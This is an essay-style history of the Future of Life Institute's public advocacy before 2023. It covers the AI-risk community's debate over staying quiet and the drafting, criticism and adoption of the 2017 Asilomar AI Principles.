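# The Future of Life Institute's public policy advocacy before 2023

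## The Future of Life Institute and the case for staying quiet

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit organisation that works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, above all advanced artificial intelligence. It makes grants, produces films and educational material, and lobbies governments, with staff in California, Washington, London and Brussels. Many people first heard of it in March 2023, when it published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their largest models for six months. By then FLI had been campaigning publicly for years. It had drawn up principles for AI research and campaigned for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. It had also lobbied the European Union to include general-purpose AI, which can serve many tasks, in its AI Act.

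Most of this was unusual among the people closest to FLI. Before 2023, a fairly small community of researchers, funders and organisations worked on catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Their main worry was existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most of them did research and advised officials and companies in private, but avoided public campaigns and lobbying. Several of them wrote down their reasons for this quiet approach.

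### Founders and money

Five people founded FLI in March 2014: Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at MIT; Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Viktoriya Krakovna, who later became a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, who later became a postdoctoral scholar at Tufts University. FLI's *Our history* instead dates the founding to May 2014, the month of a launch event at MIT. Volunteers coordinated by Krakovna ran the organisation at first, according to FLI's *About us*. It stayed fairly small, with about two dozen employees across the United States and Europe according to Brendan Bordelon's *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (2024). FLI's *Our people* still lists all five founders as board members.

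The early money went to research. Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015, which FLI used to start what it describes as the world's first peer-reviewed grant programme for AI safety. The first round gave $7 million to 37 projects. Other support was modest by comparison. *Future of Life Institute*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, lists $1.9 million from the funder Open Philanthropy and 1,500 donations in all between 2014 and December 2022. The forum is a discussion site for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

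In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave FLI cryptocurrency valued at about $665 million. FLI turned most of it into an endowment, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups. FLI calls the gift "large and unconditional" and credits it with helping to guarantee the organisation's independence. That seems fair, since FLI took in only $624,714 in 2023, $600,000 of it from one person, and in 2025 it again did little fundraising and covered the gap from its own funds. It therefore has less need than most organisations to keep other funders happy, including any who would rather it said less.

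FLI published its principles and its best-known film in 2017, four years before Buterin's gift and on a far smaller budget, so the money cannot explain either of them. FLI's work on EU law began in 2020 and continued after the gift.

### The Puerto Rico conference and the research letter

FLI's first steps were cautious. From 2 to 5 January 2015, it brought AI researchers from universities and companies to Puerto Rico, along with experts in economics, law and ethics. The stated purpose was to find promising research directions. FLI had drafted an open letter, which it circulated among attendees and published on 12 January. The more than 150 initial signatories included the founders of DeepMind, the Berkeley computer science professor Stuart Russell, and Stephen Hawking and Musk, who both sat on FLI's scientific advisory board.

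In four paragraphs, the letter's signatories wrote that AI could bring huge benefits, perhaps even an end to disease and poverty, and called for research on how to get those benefits while avoiding the pitfalls. Russell, Tegmark and their colleague Daniel Dewey described that research in an accompanying twelve-page document and divided the technical problems into four kinds. Verification means checking that engineers built a system correctly, and validity means checking that they built the right system. Security means protecting the system against attack. Control means ensuring that people can still correct a system that turns out to be wrong.

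"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" barely mentions governments. It raises autonomous weapons as a subject for scholars, who could study whether states should ban them, how a ban should define autonomy, and who should be responsible for malfunctions if there is no ban. In January 2015 FLI asked very little of governments, though it later took a public position on whether to ban these weapons and asked governments to act on it.

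The letter's mild tone was deliberate. Tegmark wanted signatures from people who saw superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, as an existential risk. He also wanted them from people like the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who thought one-sided press coverage of the dangers was hurting the field's reputation. Bart Selman of Cornell University, who signed the letter, described it as informative for policymakers and the public without being alarmist. A text that both camps would sign probably could not have asked a legislature for anything specific.

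### Nobody knew what to ask for

Carrick Flynn gave the fullest early statement of the quiet approach in September 2017, in advice to people who wanted careers in AI policy. Flynn recruited staff for the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied existential risk, and managed its AI strategy programme. He was writing in a personal capacity, but he said there was a wide consensus in the community that it was too early to propose concrete policies.

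Flynn mainly argued that the important questions were still too tangled to answer. Researchers did not know whether advanced AI would arrive gradually or suddenly, whether one project or many would lead, or which institutions would help. He called the work of pulling such questions apart "disentanglement research" and thought that very few people were good at it, counting himself among those who had tried and failed. He thought most policy work had to wait until they made progress. The questions he listed as open included whether intellectual property law for machine learning should be tighter or looser, whether a country should set up a national AI laboratory, whether developers should face strict liability for accidents (paying even if they were not careless), and how to regulate autonomous weapons.

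Flynn could confidently recommend only three things to a government: paying for safety research, committing to use AI for the common good, and avoiding arms races. More tentatively, he suggested that governments fund joint research projects in neutral countries. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who commented on a draft, thought even that was too specific. He agreed that arms races were probably bad but saw many possible ways to prevent one, and thought a big new international project might leak information and politicise the issue.

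Little had changed four years later. Luke Muehlhauser led grantmaking on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the area. In 2021 he explained to other longtermists (people who give great moral weight to the distant future) why he found it so hard to spend the money well. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing what to aim for with other veterans of the field, and they agreed on very little. They could not settle whether slower AI progress would make catastrophe more or less likely, and Muehlhauser suspected there was less agreement on such questions than a few years before. He also thought there were only a few thousand committed longtermists in the world. Open Philanthropy did fund some advocacy, but only for the few goals its staff had come to think were clearly worth pursuing.

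Muehlhauser therefore advised individuals to build skills and credibility over many years, ideally inside governments or leading AI companies, so that they could help when the decisive period came. He guessed that this period would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last from two to fifteen years. Many people took such advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a pipeline of talent from the AI safety movement into AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government.

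### Bad rules are hard to undo

Flynn thought that a bad request would be hard to take back, which made not knowing what to ask for a more serious problem. A legislature that has just passed a law, after people lobbied for it, is unlikely to pass the opposite law soon afterwards. Early choices also shape later ones, because agencies and companies organise themselves around the first rules. On most questions, he therefore recommended waiting until the overall picture was clear and then pushing hard for whatever looked best.

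Flynn's argument was about timing, and he had no objection to politics itself. His list of useful careers included lobbying, public relations and party politics, and he wanted a large body of people ready to mobilise once the strategy was settled. But his doubts about acting early went far enough that he mentioned, in an endnote, having heard plausible, if weak, arguments that it might be harmful to oppose autonomous weapons, or to draw wide attention to the problems of AI at all. He found these ideas very counterintuitive. Two months later FLI released *Slaughterbots*, a short film that opposed autonomous weapons and drew wide attention to the problems of AI.

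Another version of the worry was about the competence of regulators. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay written at the research group AI Impacts, Katja Grace (2022) listed reasons she had heard for not trying to slow AI down, most of which she wanted to dispute. One was that regulators would not understand advanced AI, since it did not yet exist, and would stubbornly keep to the wrong rules. A frightened public might likewise demand measures that did nothing about the real danger. Grace replied that ignorance matters much less for slowing a technology down than for steering it, since regulators who understand little about an industry slow it down all the time, usually without intending to. Her reply is more useful to a campaigner who wants delay than to one who wants a well-drafted treaty or a workable product law.

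### The fear of a race

A government told that AI could decide the balance of power may conclude that it needs to get the technology first. Flynn warned that starting an arms race is much easier than stopping one. Events that month gave his point some support. A reader with inside knowledge of Washington replied that policymakers there had paid little attention to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, but had certainly noticed Vladimir Putin's recent remarks on the strategic importance of AI.

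By 2022 people were using a somewhat different version of the race argument against proposals to slow AI down. Grace attributes this version to the blogger Scott Alexander. If safety advocates in the United States succeed in slowing AI, they will mostly slow American projects, and developers elsewhere will develop advanced AI first. The same applies among companies, because public criticism is likely to affect the friendly and careful ones most. Worldwide coordination could prevent this in principle, but it looked very difficult.

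Grace answered with some simple games. In an ordinary arms race, each of two players holds ten units of wealth. Building weapons costs one unit, and a player who builds while the other does not takes everything the other has. She then changed the rules so that building might destroy both players' wealth, whoever did it. Her rules give one player these results:

| Chance that building destroys everything | Neither builds | Only this player builds | Only the other builds | Both build |
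|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +9 | −10 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| Certain | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

With no risk of destruction, building is the better choice whatever the other player does, so both build and both end up poorer. With these payoffs, that race logic holds up to a 45 per cent chance of destruction. At 50 per cent, each player does best by copying the other, and if both hold back, neither has a reason to change course. Above 90 per cent, there is never a reason to build. The numbers are invented, as Grace points out, and real stakes would move the thresholds. She argued that whether "we are in an arms race" depends on how dangerous one thinks the technology is, and that people who feared extinction were using a model that fits a safe technology.

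She also built a more detailed model in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety. In one example, a failure to control the AI led to doom only 7 per cent of the time, and the rival put everything into speed. The best response was still to put everything into safety, because half of that safety work carried over to the rival. These models are about whether to race, and they do not show whether a public campaign would set off a race between governments that had not been thinking about one, which was closer to Flynn's concern in 2017.

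### Staying friends with AI researchers

The AI risk community also had a more personal reason for restraint, because many of the people building AI were its friends and colleagues. In an essay released on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), Alexander asked his audience to imagine that oil companies and environmental groups belonged to one "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. He said AI safety worked the same way. Two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, which were also the two biggest companies making AI more capable.

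Alexander opposed agitating for AI regulation. In Grace's summary, he argued that it would amount to betraying the researchers who build AI, whose goodwill was valuable because it helped to ensure that their labs took safety seriously. He also set out the case for a more hostile stance. Many people in AI safety believed that AI beyond human control could end the world and that the best hope was delay, so perhaps they should agitate for regulation as environmentalists do. He noted that the EU's restrictions on genetically modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power had effectively stopped those industries.

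Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whom Grace quotes, expected attempts at regulation to fail outright. He reasoned that politicians, voters and businesses all like scientific progress, which creates jobs and cures diseases, and safety advocates would be asking for less of it. Trying would also lead AI researchers to see the advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". According to Grace, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, also worried that spreading fear about AI would alienate the top labs.

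Grace thought this misjudged who was on which side. In surveys of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave AI a 5 to 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity, so campaigners for caution were asking for something many researchers might want too. She accepted that some people in the labs might react badly, but wanted others to call that a risk of punishment rather than talk of betrayal. Many people outside the AI safety community also had a stake and could campaign without betraying anyone.

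Grace suspected that reasons like these did not account for all of the silence. She thought some people loved the technology or hoped to live to enjoy it, while others disliked conflict or heard "slow down AI" and thought of sabotage. She agreed with another writer that there had been a "quasi-taboo" on the subject. She said that she was describing her own corner of a large community, and that things might be different in Washington. Still, when she wrote on 22 December 2022, she felt she had to argue for thinking about the question at all.

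There had been dissent much earlier. The reader who told Flynn about Washington in 2017 also argued that waiting had drawbacks of its own. Other people, less interested in getting things right, would write the first policies and gain standing from it. Officials tend to keep their first impression of a subject, so it would be better if they first encountered AI as a safety problem than as a source of military advantage. Public proposals also attract critics who improve them. The reader accepted that most recommendations would be uncertain for a long time, but thought the community should claim a place in the debate anyway.

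### What FLI did instead

FLI began its advocacy well before its colleagues had settled the debate over staying quiet. In January 2017 it held a second conference, at Asilomar in California, which produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. It campaigned against autonomous weapons through open letters, a pledge, the film *Slaughterbots* and appearances at the United Nations. From 2020 it pressed the EU to write its AI law with future systems in mind, an effort that became lobbying over general-purpose AI.

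FLI rates the results highly. It counts the Asilomar principles among the earliest and most influential of their kind and says *Slaughterbots* has been viewed over 100 million times. In the Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026), its leaders describe the EU's AI Act as a milestone that they "helped shape". An advocacy organisation has an incentive to make such claims, though they may be true. But other groups were calling for a ban on autonomous weapons before FLI existed, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 would have drawn European lawmakers' attention to general-purpose AI even without FLI's lobbying. Assessing each of the three efforts therefore means finding out what changed after FLI acted and whether it would have changed anyway.

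## The Asilomar AI Principles: how they were agreed and who adopted them

In January 2017, two years after the Puerto Rico meeting, FLI held its second AI conference at the Asilomar Conference Grounds in Pacific Grove, California. The main conference ran from 5 to 8 January, after a two-day workshop for researchers with FLI grants. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists more than 150 participants. Many held senior posts at AI companies, including Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, Eric Schmidt of Google and Yann LeCun of Facebook. Economists, philosophers and lawyers also attended, as did the head of the American Civil Liberties Union and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. The sponsors included Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy.

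Asilomar was already known for a meeting in February 1975, when about 140 scientists, most of them molecular biologists, discussed the hazards of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Researchers had voluntarily stopped some experiments, and the attendees worked out conditions for resuming them. A year later the US National Institutes of Health turned those conditions into guidelines for the research it funded. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), a critique of FLI's principles, traces back to that meeting a series of later conferences at which experts proposed rules for their own field. No funding agency backed FLI's principles, which remained voluntary.

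FLI also wanted to make AI safety research respectable. Scott Alexander, who attended, wrote in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), on his blog Slate Star Codex, that the event was partly a coming-out party for the field. FLI scheduled an afternoon on superintelligence among sessions on jobs, weapons and biased algorithms, so researchers could attend without admitting an interest in superintelligence. One speaker described a postdoc who hid his AI safety research from his professor, then learned that the professor was secretly studying it too. The conference suited the quiet approach well enough because its audience was mostly researchers, but the list of principles was meant for a wider public.

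### From a pile of reports to a final vote

FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers drafted the principles. They read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of views on how people should manage the technology. They then looked for overlaps and condensed the list into draft principles. Before the conference, they surveyed attendees for improvements and additions and revised the draft heavily.

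At Asilomar, attendees worked through the revised list in small groups. They improved some principles, added several new ones, and wrote competing versions of a few. FLI then surveyed all the attendees on how far they supported each version, and kept the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent of them supported.

Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who attended and signed, thought the first step was the most useful. Stanford University, the engineers' association IEEE and the White House had all recently published proposals. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), he called FLI's effort something like a "meta-analysis" of these, which avoided adding yet another list written from scratch. Much of the content therefore came from outside FLI, which makes its later influence harder to trace.

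Alexander thought most of the drafts discussed in the group sessions were "generic platitudes" and found it very funny to watch brilliant people argue over them. A philosophy professor moderated his own table, explaining the moral ideas behind each proposal and leading the group to an answer that seemed obvious in hindsight. At other tables, some people rolled their eyes at the project while others became emotionally invested in it, and he heard that a few groups nearly came to blows.

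### What a 90 per cent rule selects for

A threshold of 90 per cent lets a small minority block a proposal. If 150 people vote, sixteen can defeat it. Precise wording is therefore risky, because each detail gives somebody a reason to object. If a draft contains three specific commitments, and a different 4 per cent of the room objects to each, any one of them would pass on its own with 96 per cent, but the full draft would fail with 88 per cent. A version without them might pass easily. Since attendees voted on rival versions of some principles, one would expect the vaguer version to have usually won.

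The rule shows that few people in the room objected to any of the 23 principles, but not how much they cared about them. A principle that everyone found harmless would have passed as easily as one that everyone thought urgent, and FLI's account of the process gives no scores that might distinguish the two.

FLI also chose who voted. It wanted to discern "the AI community's shared vision for AI, should it exist", but agreement among 90 per cent of its guests may not have reflected similar agreement among AI researchers. Alexander noted that most attendees were American or European and lacked good contacts with AI researchers in China and Russia. Lin doubted that there was an AI community. He saw a patchwork of programmers, roboticists and data scientists with no common training, licensing or professional code.

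Still, Alexander says that many of the well-known AI researchers there were publicly sceptical about superintelligence. The attendee list also included Oren Etzioni, who had worried in 2015 about one-sided coverage of AI's dangers. FLI's 2015 open letter had mentioned only "pitfalls", but two years later at least 90 per cent of this mixed group accepted a sentence about existential risks. That was progress for FLI, even if the sentence was cautious. Alexander thought the conference had done a great job of creating a belief that everyone valued alignment research, "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

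### The text

The principles fall into three groups: five on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on what FLI calls longer-term issues. FLI's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) gives the full text. Most of the principles are a single sentence, and none includes a request for legislation.

The research principles are addressed mainly to scientists and their funders, who should aim for beneficial intelligence, pay for research on how to achieve it, talk to policymakers, and build a culture of trust and transparency. The most demanding is Principle 5, on race avoidance, under which teams developing AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Alexander's notes explain the worry that if two teams are equally close to superintelligence and the first to finish gains a huge advantage, each has a reason to skip safety testing. Some attendees concluded that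 such races called for regulation within a country and cooperation between countries. The principle includes only cooperation between teams. A promise to cooperate doesn't change the payoffs, and in Katja Grace's simplest arms race, described earlier, those payoffs make building the better choice whatever the other side does. Lin accepted the aim but thought it depended on a cooperative culture that such a fragmented field would struggle to develop.

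Most of the principles on ethics and values would fit in almost any document about AI. They cover safety, privacy, human control, human dignity and sharing the benefits widely. Under two of the principles, people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm, and a system involved in a judicial decision should give reasons that a competent person can check.

Principle 18, the last in this group, reads in full: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." Brakel and Uuk, FLI's two EU staff members, said in *AMA*, a question-and-answer session they held in January 2022, that it received more support from the attending experts than any other principle. They gave this as one reason for FLI's work on autonomous weapons, which had begun with an open letter in 2015. But the principle is weaker than the ban FLI went on to campaign for, because a general who wants such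 weapons can still oppose an arms race in them.

FLI's own concerns are clearest in the longer-term group, which also has some of the strongest language. Almost all of the 23 principles use "should". Only three use "must", and two of them are in this group, principle 21 on catastrophic risks and principle 22 on self-improving AI. The third is on personal data and liberty.

Under principle 21, risks from AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", must be subject to planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". How much effort this requires depends almost entirely on how one measures expected impact. Lin gave the example of a catastrophe that would affect everyone in the world and had a probability of 0.000001 per cent (one in 100 million). If it would kill 8 billion people, the expected loss is 80 lives, which would justify a fairly modest effort. If one also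 counts all the people who would never be born, as many longtermists do, the same probability could justify almost unlimited spending. Lin worried that very large numbers would swamp the calculation. Two people could sign principle 21 in good faith and disagree about the right budget by a factor of a million, and someone who thought the danger negligible could also sign it.

Principle 22 is narrower. It requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity. It comes closest to a rule that a regulator could apply, because it identifies a kind of system and sets a requirement for it. But it doesn't specify what the measures are, who would impose them, or how anyone would know in advance that growth would be rapid.

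Principle 23 states that developers should build superintelligence only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals" and for everyone's benefit, not for that of a single country or company. Lin called it perhaps the most ambitious of the principles and asked whose ideals these would be, since everyone would propose their own. The principle also assumes that developing superintelligence could be acceptable if its purpose was good enough, a view FLI now holds only with further conditions.

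### Objections from inside and outside the room

Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles but was uneasy about one of them. Under principle 19, people should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities" because experts disagree. Weld agreed with the wording because, as a scientist, he opposed all unjustified assumptions. But the suggestion that superhuman AI might arrive very soon bothered him, because he thought it distracted people from nearer problems such as job losses and terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, took the same principle as a reason to assume that AI would become maximally capable and to prepare for that. The two comments appear side by side on FLI's website.

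Weld had a point about the wording. The principle warns against assuming a low limit on AI's capabilities but not against assuming there is no limit, so it gently pushes people who accept it towards taking superintelligence seriously. That may well have been right, and nine years of progress have supported Yampolskiy's reading more than Weld's. But the two agreed on very little beyond the sentence itself, so their signatures are weak evidence of a shared view.

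Bill Hibbard, who had written about AI safety and attended the Puerto Rico conference, refused to sign the principles. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017), he argued that the two principles on explaining harm and judicial decisions were much too narrow. He wanted developers to disclose what every advanced AI system was for and how it worked. Otherwise, he argued, the public could not know how these systems affected them, because the effects would often be too subtle to notice. The public would also have to trust "technology elites" to interpret the principles' many ambiguities fairly, since people disagree about human values and about what makes a society healthy.

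Hibbard expected two objections. The first was that disclosure would teach malicious people how to build dangerous AI. He answered that data mattered more than algorithms, and that governments could detect large AI systems by their use of processors, electricity and network bandwidth. The second was that companies and countries would lose a competitive advantage, but he thought the stakes were high enough to outweigh that. He also pointed out that neither he nor two colleagues who shared his view had been invited. With so many company executives present, three more votes would hardly have carried a strong transparency principle past a 90 per cent threshold, but they might have put one on the ballot.

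The most obvious weakness of the principles was that they were not binding. Gizmodo pointed out in 2017 that they included no provision for enforcement or updates and no call for institutional or government oversight, so developers could ignore them without consequences. FLI co-founder Anthony Aguirre defended the vagueness of the first principle, on beneficial intelligence, as an advantage at that stage. "We hope people will interpret it in many ways," he told Gizmodo. He cared more that developers thought about consequences at all. Lin thought that norms could work even without legal penalties, and gave the example of the United States, which at the time largely kept to the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines without having joined it. He was less hopeful about relying on norms as the main defence.

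FLI's early claims for the principles were modest. The organisers hoped they would provide "material for vigorous discussion and also aspirational goals", according to the *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017). The lack of enforcement is hardly a failure by that standard.

Blue and Hogan make a more political criticism. They argue that FLI used an invitation-only meeting to put longtermist concerns on the agenda, kept the public out, and strengthened the industry's hold on how society governs AI. They overstate the attendance as more than 1,000, but they are right that the meeting was invitation-only. In 2000, many organisers of the 1975 DNA conference met again, and the participants decided that their old model no longer worked, partly because commercial interests had become so strong and partly because such meetings needed a broader range of people. FLI invited a broader range than the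 biologists had, but many of those who voted on the principles worked for AI companies, to which the principles would apply.

The claim about industry control is less convincing. FLI did ask developers to regulate themselves in 2017, but it later lobbied for binding law in Brussels, where its staff cited the principles as a credential. In 2023 it published a letter asking companies to stop training their largest models. Blue and Hogan treat the letter as a continuation of the same approach, because the biologists had also called for a moratorium. But the biologists stopped their work before meeting to decide how to continue, whereas FLI called for a halt six years after its conference, and the companies it addressed had not agreed to stop.

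### Who signed

FLI opened the principles to signatures soon after the conference. More than 1,500 people had signed by 31 January 2017, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017). The Cambridge centre, which Tallinn also co-founded, had helped develop the principles. Of the 5,720 people who have now signed, 1,797 are AI and robotics researchers. The signatories include Hassabis, Musk, Stephen Hawking and the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

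FLI's page for the principles is dated 11 August 2017, seven months after the conference. The date probably has more to do with the website than with the principles, since *FLI Open Letters*, the organisation's own list, also dates FLI's research letter to October 2015, although it was published in January of that year.

In the same list, the 2015 research letter has 11,251 signatures, about twice as many as the principles. FLI's first letter on autonomous weapons has 34,378, and the 2023 letter calling for a pause has 31,810. People were much more willing to sign a specific demand than a list of values, although the letters also attracted more press attention.

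FLI has described the principles as the most widely adopted effort of their kind, though "adopted" here covers several different things. Research leaders at DeepMind, Google, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI endorsed them, but such endorsements do not bind the companies.

### California

The clearest case of official adoption is in California. In April 2018 Kevin Kiley, a member of the State Assembly, introduced ACR 215, a concurrent resolution. Such resolutions state the opinion of both houses of the legislature without making law. In *Kiley*, an article for the news service Techwire, he told Nick-Kearney that AI was about to shake the foundations of almost every policy area and that legislators had so far considered it only narrowly. The principles call for dialogue between researchers and policymakers, and he used the resolution to start one. Its early supporters were FLI and the Machine Intelligence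 Research Institute, a small research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

The California Legislature's *ACR 215* (2018) had 73 sponsors, and no legislator in either house voted against it. The Senate adopted it by 39 votes to none on 30 August. The four hearings on the resolution lasted 62 minutes in total, according to the times listed for the California Legislature.

The California Legislature's *ACR-215 23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) consists almost entirely of the principles. At the end, the legislature "expresses its support" for them as guiding values for the development of AI and for public policy. The resolution creates no duties, provides no funding and sets up no body to follow up.

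FLI's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) called the vote historic but conceded that the principles set no enforceable policies. In the same announcement, Kiley said the endorsement would help reinforce California's "competitive edge" in AI, whereas Jessica Cussins, who led FLI's AI policy work, wanted norms that would counteract "dangerous race dynamics". Both could support the same text, as one would expect of wording that had to meet a 90 per cent threshold.

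FLI deserves most of the credit for this resolution, since without its conference there would have been no principles to endorse. The resolution also shows that a group worried about existential risk could approach a legislature in 2018 without visible backlash. Carrick Flynn had warned a year earlier that bad requests to legislators are hard to undo. A resolution that imposes no duties carries little of that risk, but it also can't achieve much.

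In June 2023, with ChatGPT in the news, Assembly member Josh Hoover introduced a second resolution, which the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described as virtually identical to the first. The California Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023) passed the Assembly by 74 votes to none on 14 August, as part of a calendar of uncontested items. The Senate sent it to its Judiciary Committee nine days later and never voted on it. The California Legislature's *Senate Concurrent Resolution No. 17* (2023), which supported the principles in the Biden White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", completed its passage on the day of that referral. There is no sign that senators objected to the Asilomar principles, and they may have thought that one such resolution was enough.

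The committee's analysis of ACR 96 suggests that its staff had absorbed little of the principles' wording. They mentioned the May 2023 statement in which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among others, called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and wrote that the resolution did not specifically address that existential threat. Yet principle 21, which they had copied out in full a page earlier, refers to existential risks. They also described the principles as putting people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits, though the text does not mention profits. No organisation, including FLI, had registered support for the resolution or opposition to it.

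Aguirre also testified in Vermont in 2021. Testimony is something FLI supplied, however, and California remains the state whose legislature formally endorsed the principles.

### The United Nations and the OECD

In January 2022, Brakel and Uuk described FLI as the civil society champion, alongside the governments of France and Finland, of the AI recommendations in the UN Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, a plan for international work on digital technology. Champions help to carry particular recommendations forward. The description is FLI's own, but it shows that two governments were willing to work with an organisation known for its worries about existential risk. That is more access than many in the AI risk community had sought. However, FLI was promoting the UN's recommendations in that role, so the role doesn't mean that the UN adopted the Asilomar principles.

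The largest claim made for the Asilomar principles is that they influenced the AI principles agreed in May 2019 by the governments of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD principles have much more official weight than anything from Asilomar, so influencing them would be an important result for FLI. The claim has some basis. In *Asilomar AI Principles*, a short profile on its website, FLI describes the Asilomar principles as "broadly recognized as formative" for later work on AI ethics and governance. Blue and Hogan, who are not trying to promote FLI, also credit them with setting the agenda for later frameworks, and cite a 2020 survey by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues.

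But the OECD had its own expert group, and by 2019 it could draw on dozens of other lists of AI principles. Its five principles concern inclusive growth, human-centred values, transparency, security and safety, and accountability. Overlap on these subjects is weak evidence of FLI's influence, since FLI had condensed its own list from earlier reports. A clause on superintelligence or self-improving AI would have been much better evidence, but the OECD's principles contained neither.

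### Which clauses spread

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents with ethical principles or guidelines for AI, including FLI's, and sorted their contents into eleven themes. The table lists these themes beside the closest Asilomar principles. The matches are approximate because Jobin and colleagues did not publish their results in this form.

| Theme | Documents out of 84 | Closest Asilomar principles |
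|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 4, 7 and 8, the last two only for harm and judicial decisions |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 14 and 15, on sharing benefits, with nothing on bias |
| Avoiding harm | 60 | 6 and 17 |
| Responsibility | 60 | 9 |
| Privacy | 47 | 12 and 13 |
| Doing good | 41 | 1 and 14 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 11, 13 and 16 |
| Trust | 28 | 4 |
| Sustainability | 14 | None |
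| Dignity | 13 | 11 |
| Solidarity | 6 | 15 |
| Catastrophe, self-improvement, superintelligence | No separate theme | 19 to 23 |

None of the eleven themes corresponds to the longer-term group. In the documents, harm mostly meant discrimination, violations of privacy or bodily injury. Jobin and colleagues also list less common meanings, such as loss of trust, loss of skills and damage to infrastructure, but not catastrophe.

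This evidence is limited because Jobin and colleagues grouped words under broad headings, so a sentence about existential risk could have been placed under avoiding harm without appearing in their summary. That must have happened at least once, since the collection included FLI's own document. It also included OpenAI's charter and a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, written partly by existential risk researchers. Clauses on catastrophe were therefore rare, though not unique to FLI. A little of FLI's vocabulary also appears in the study, which lists "non-subversion", the unusual title of principle 17, among the terms grouped under avoiding harm.

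The general clauses also don't look much like copies of FLI's. Transparency was the most common theme by a clear margin, and the Asilomar principles treat it narrowly, as Hibbard had complained. Fairness came second, mostly in the sense of avoiding bias and discrimination, and no Asilomar principle mentions either. If later authors had used FLI's list as a template, their two most common themes would probably be ones it covered well.

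About 88 per cent of the documents appeared after 2016, so FLI was early and may have encouraged others to write their own lists. But governments and companies were already worried about biased algorithms and personal data, and would probably have written many of these documents without FLI. The Council of Europe (2020) also found that guidelines tended to agree on generic principles. FLI's contribution was more distinctive where fewer people followed it.

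The Asilomar format has lasted longer than some of the content. In April 2026, more than 100 experts met at the same conference grounds to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security. They produced another set of "Asilomar Principles", which Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) published that June in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*. These principles do deal with catastrophe, and the conference secretariat adopted them on the basis of the discussions, without requiring nine in ten participants to agree on a text. It is unclear how much the format owes to FLI and how much to the biologists of 1975.

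### Race avoidance and the companies

Principle 5 set a standard for the company leaders who signed, including Hassabis, Musk and Amodei. OpenAI's 2018 charter went further, promising to stop competing with another careful project and start assisting it if that project came close to building human-level AI first. In 2023 rival chief executives signed the same one-sentence warning about extinction, but it included no agreement about how to test a model or when to hold one back.

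The number of rivals grew when Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021, and again when Musk founded xAI in 2023. People who had been at Asilomar came to lead four competing developers. FLI published its pause letter in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. In it, FLI quoted principle 20, under which people should plan for advanced AI "with commensurate care and resources", and complained that the companies were not doing so.

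Development continued, and in May 2026 FLI's newsletter reported that Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos, had alarmed politicians and financiers. Two months later it covered what AI companies thought of a pause. None of this proves a breach of principle 5, because teams can compete hard and still keep to high safety standards, and the principle doesn't set any standards to judge them by. The principle does not seem to have prevented the kind of competition that worried people at the conference, but it is much harder to know whether it made anyone more careful.

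In October 2025, FLI published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The statement has gathered 106,385 signatures, more than eighteen times as many as the Asilomar principles.

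## Open letters and a pledge against autonomous weapons

FLI had been asking governments to ban autonomous weapons for about a year and a half when the Asilomar attendees agreed in January 2017 that people should avoid an arms race in them. It campaigned by collecting signatures from the people who knew how to build such weapons. Diplomats could hardly dismiss several thousand AI researchers as ignorant of the technology, the way they could dismiss a peace group.

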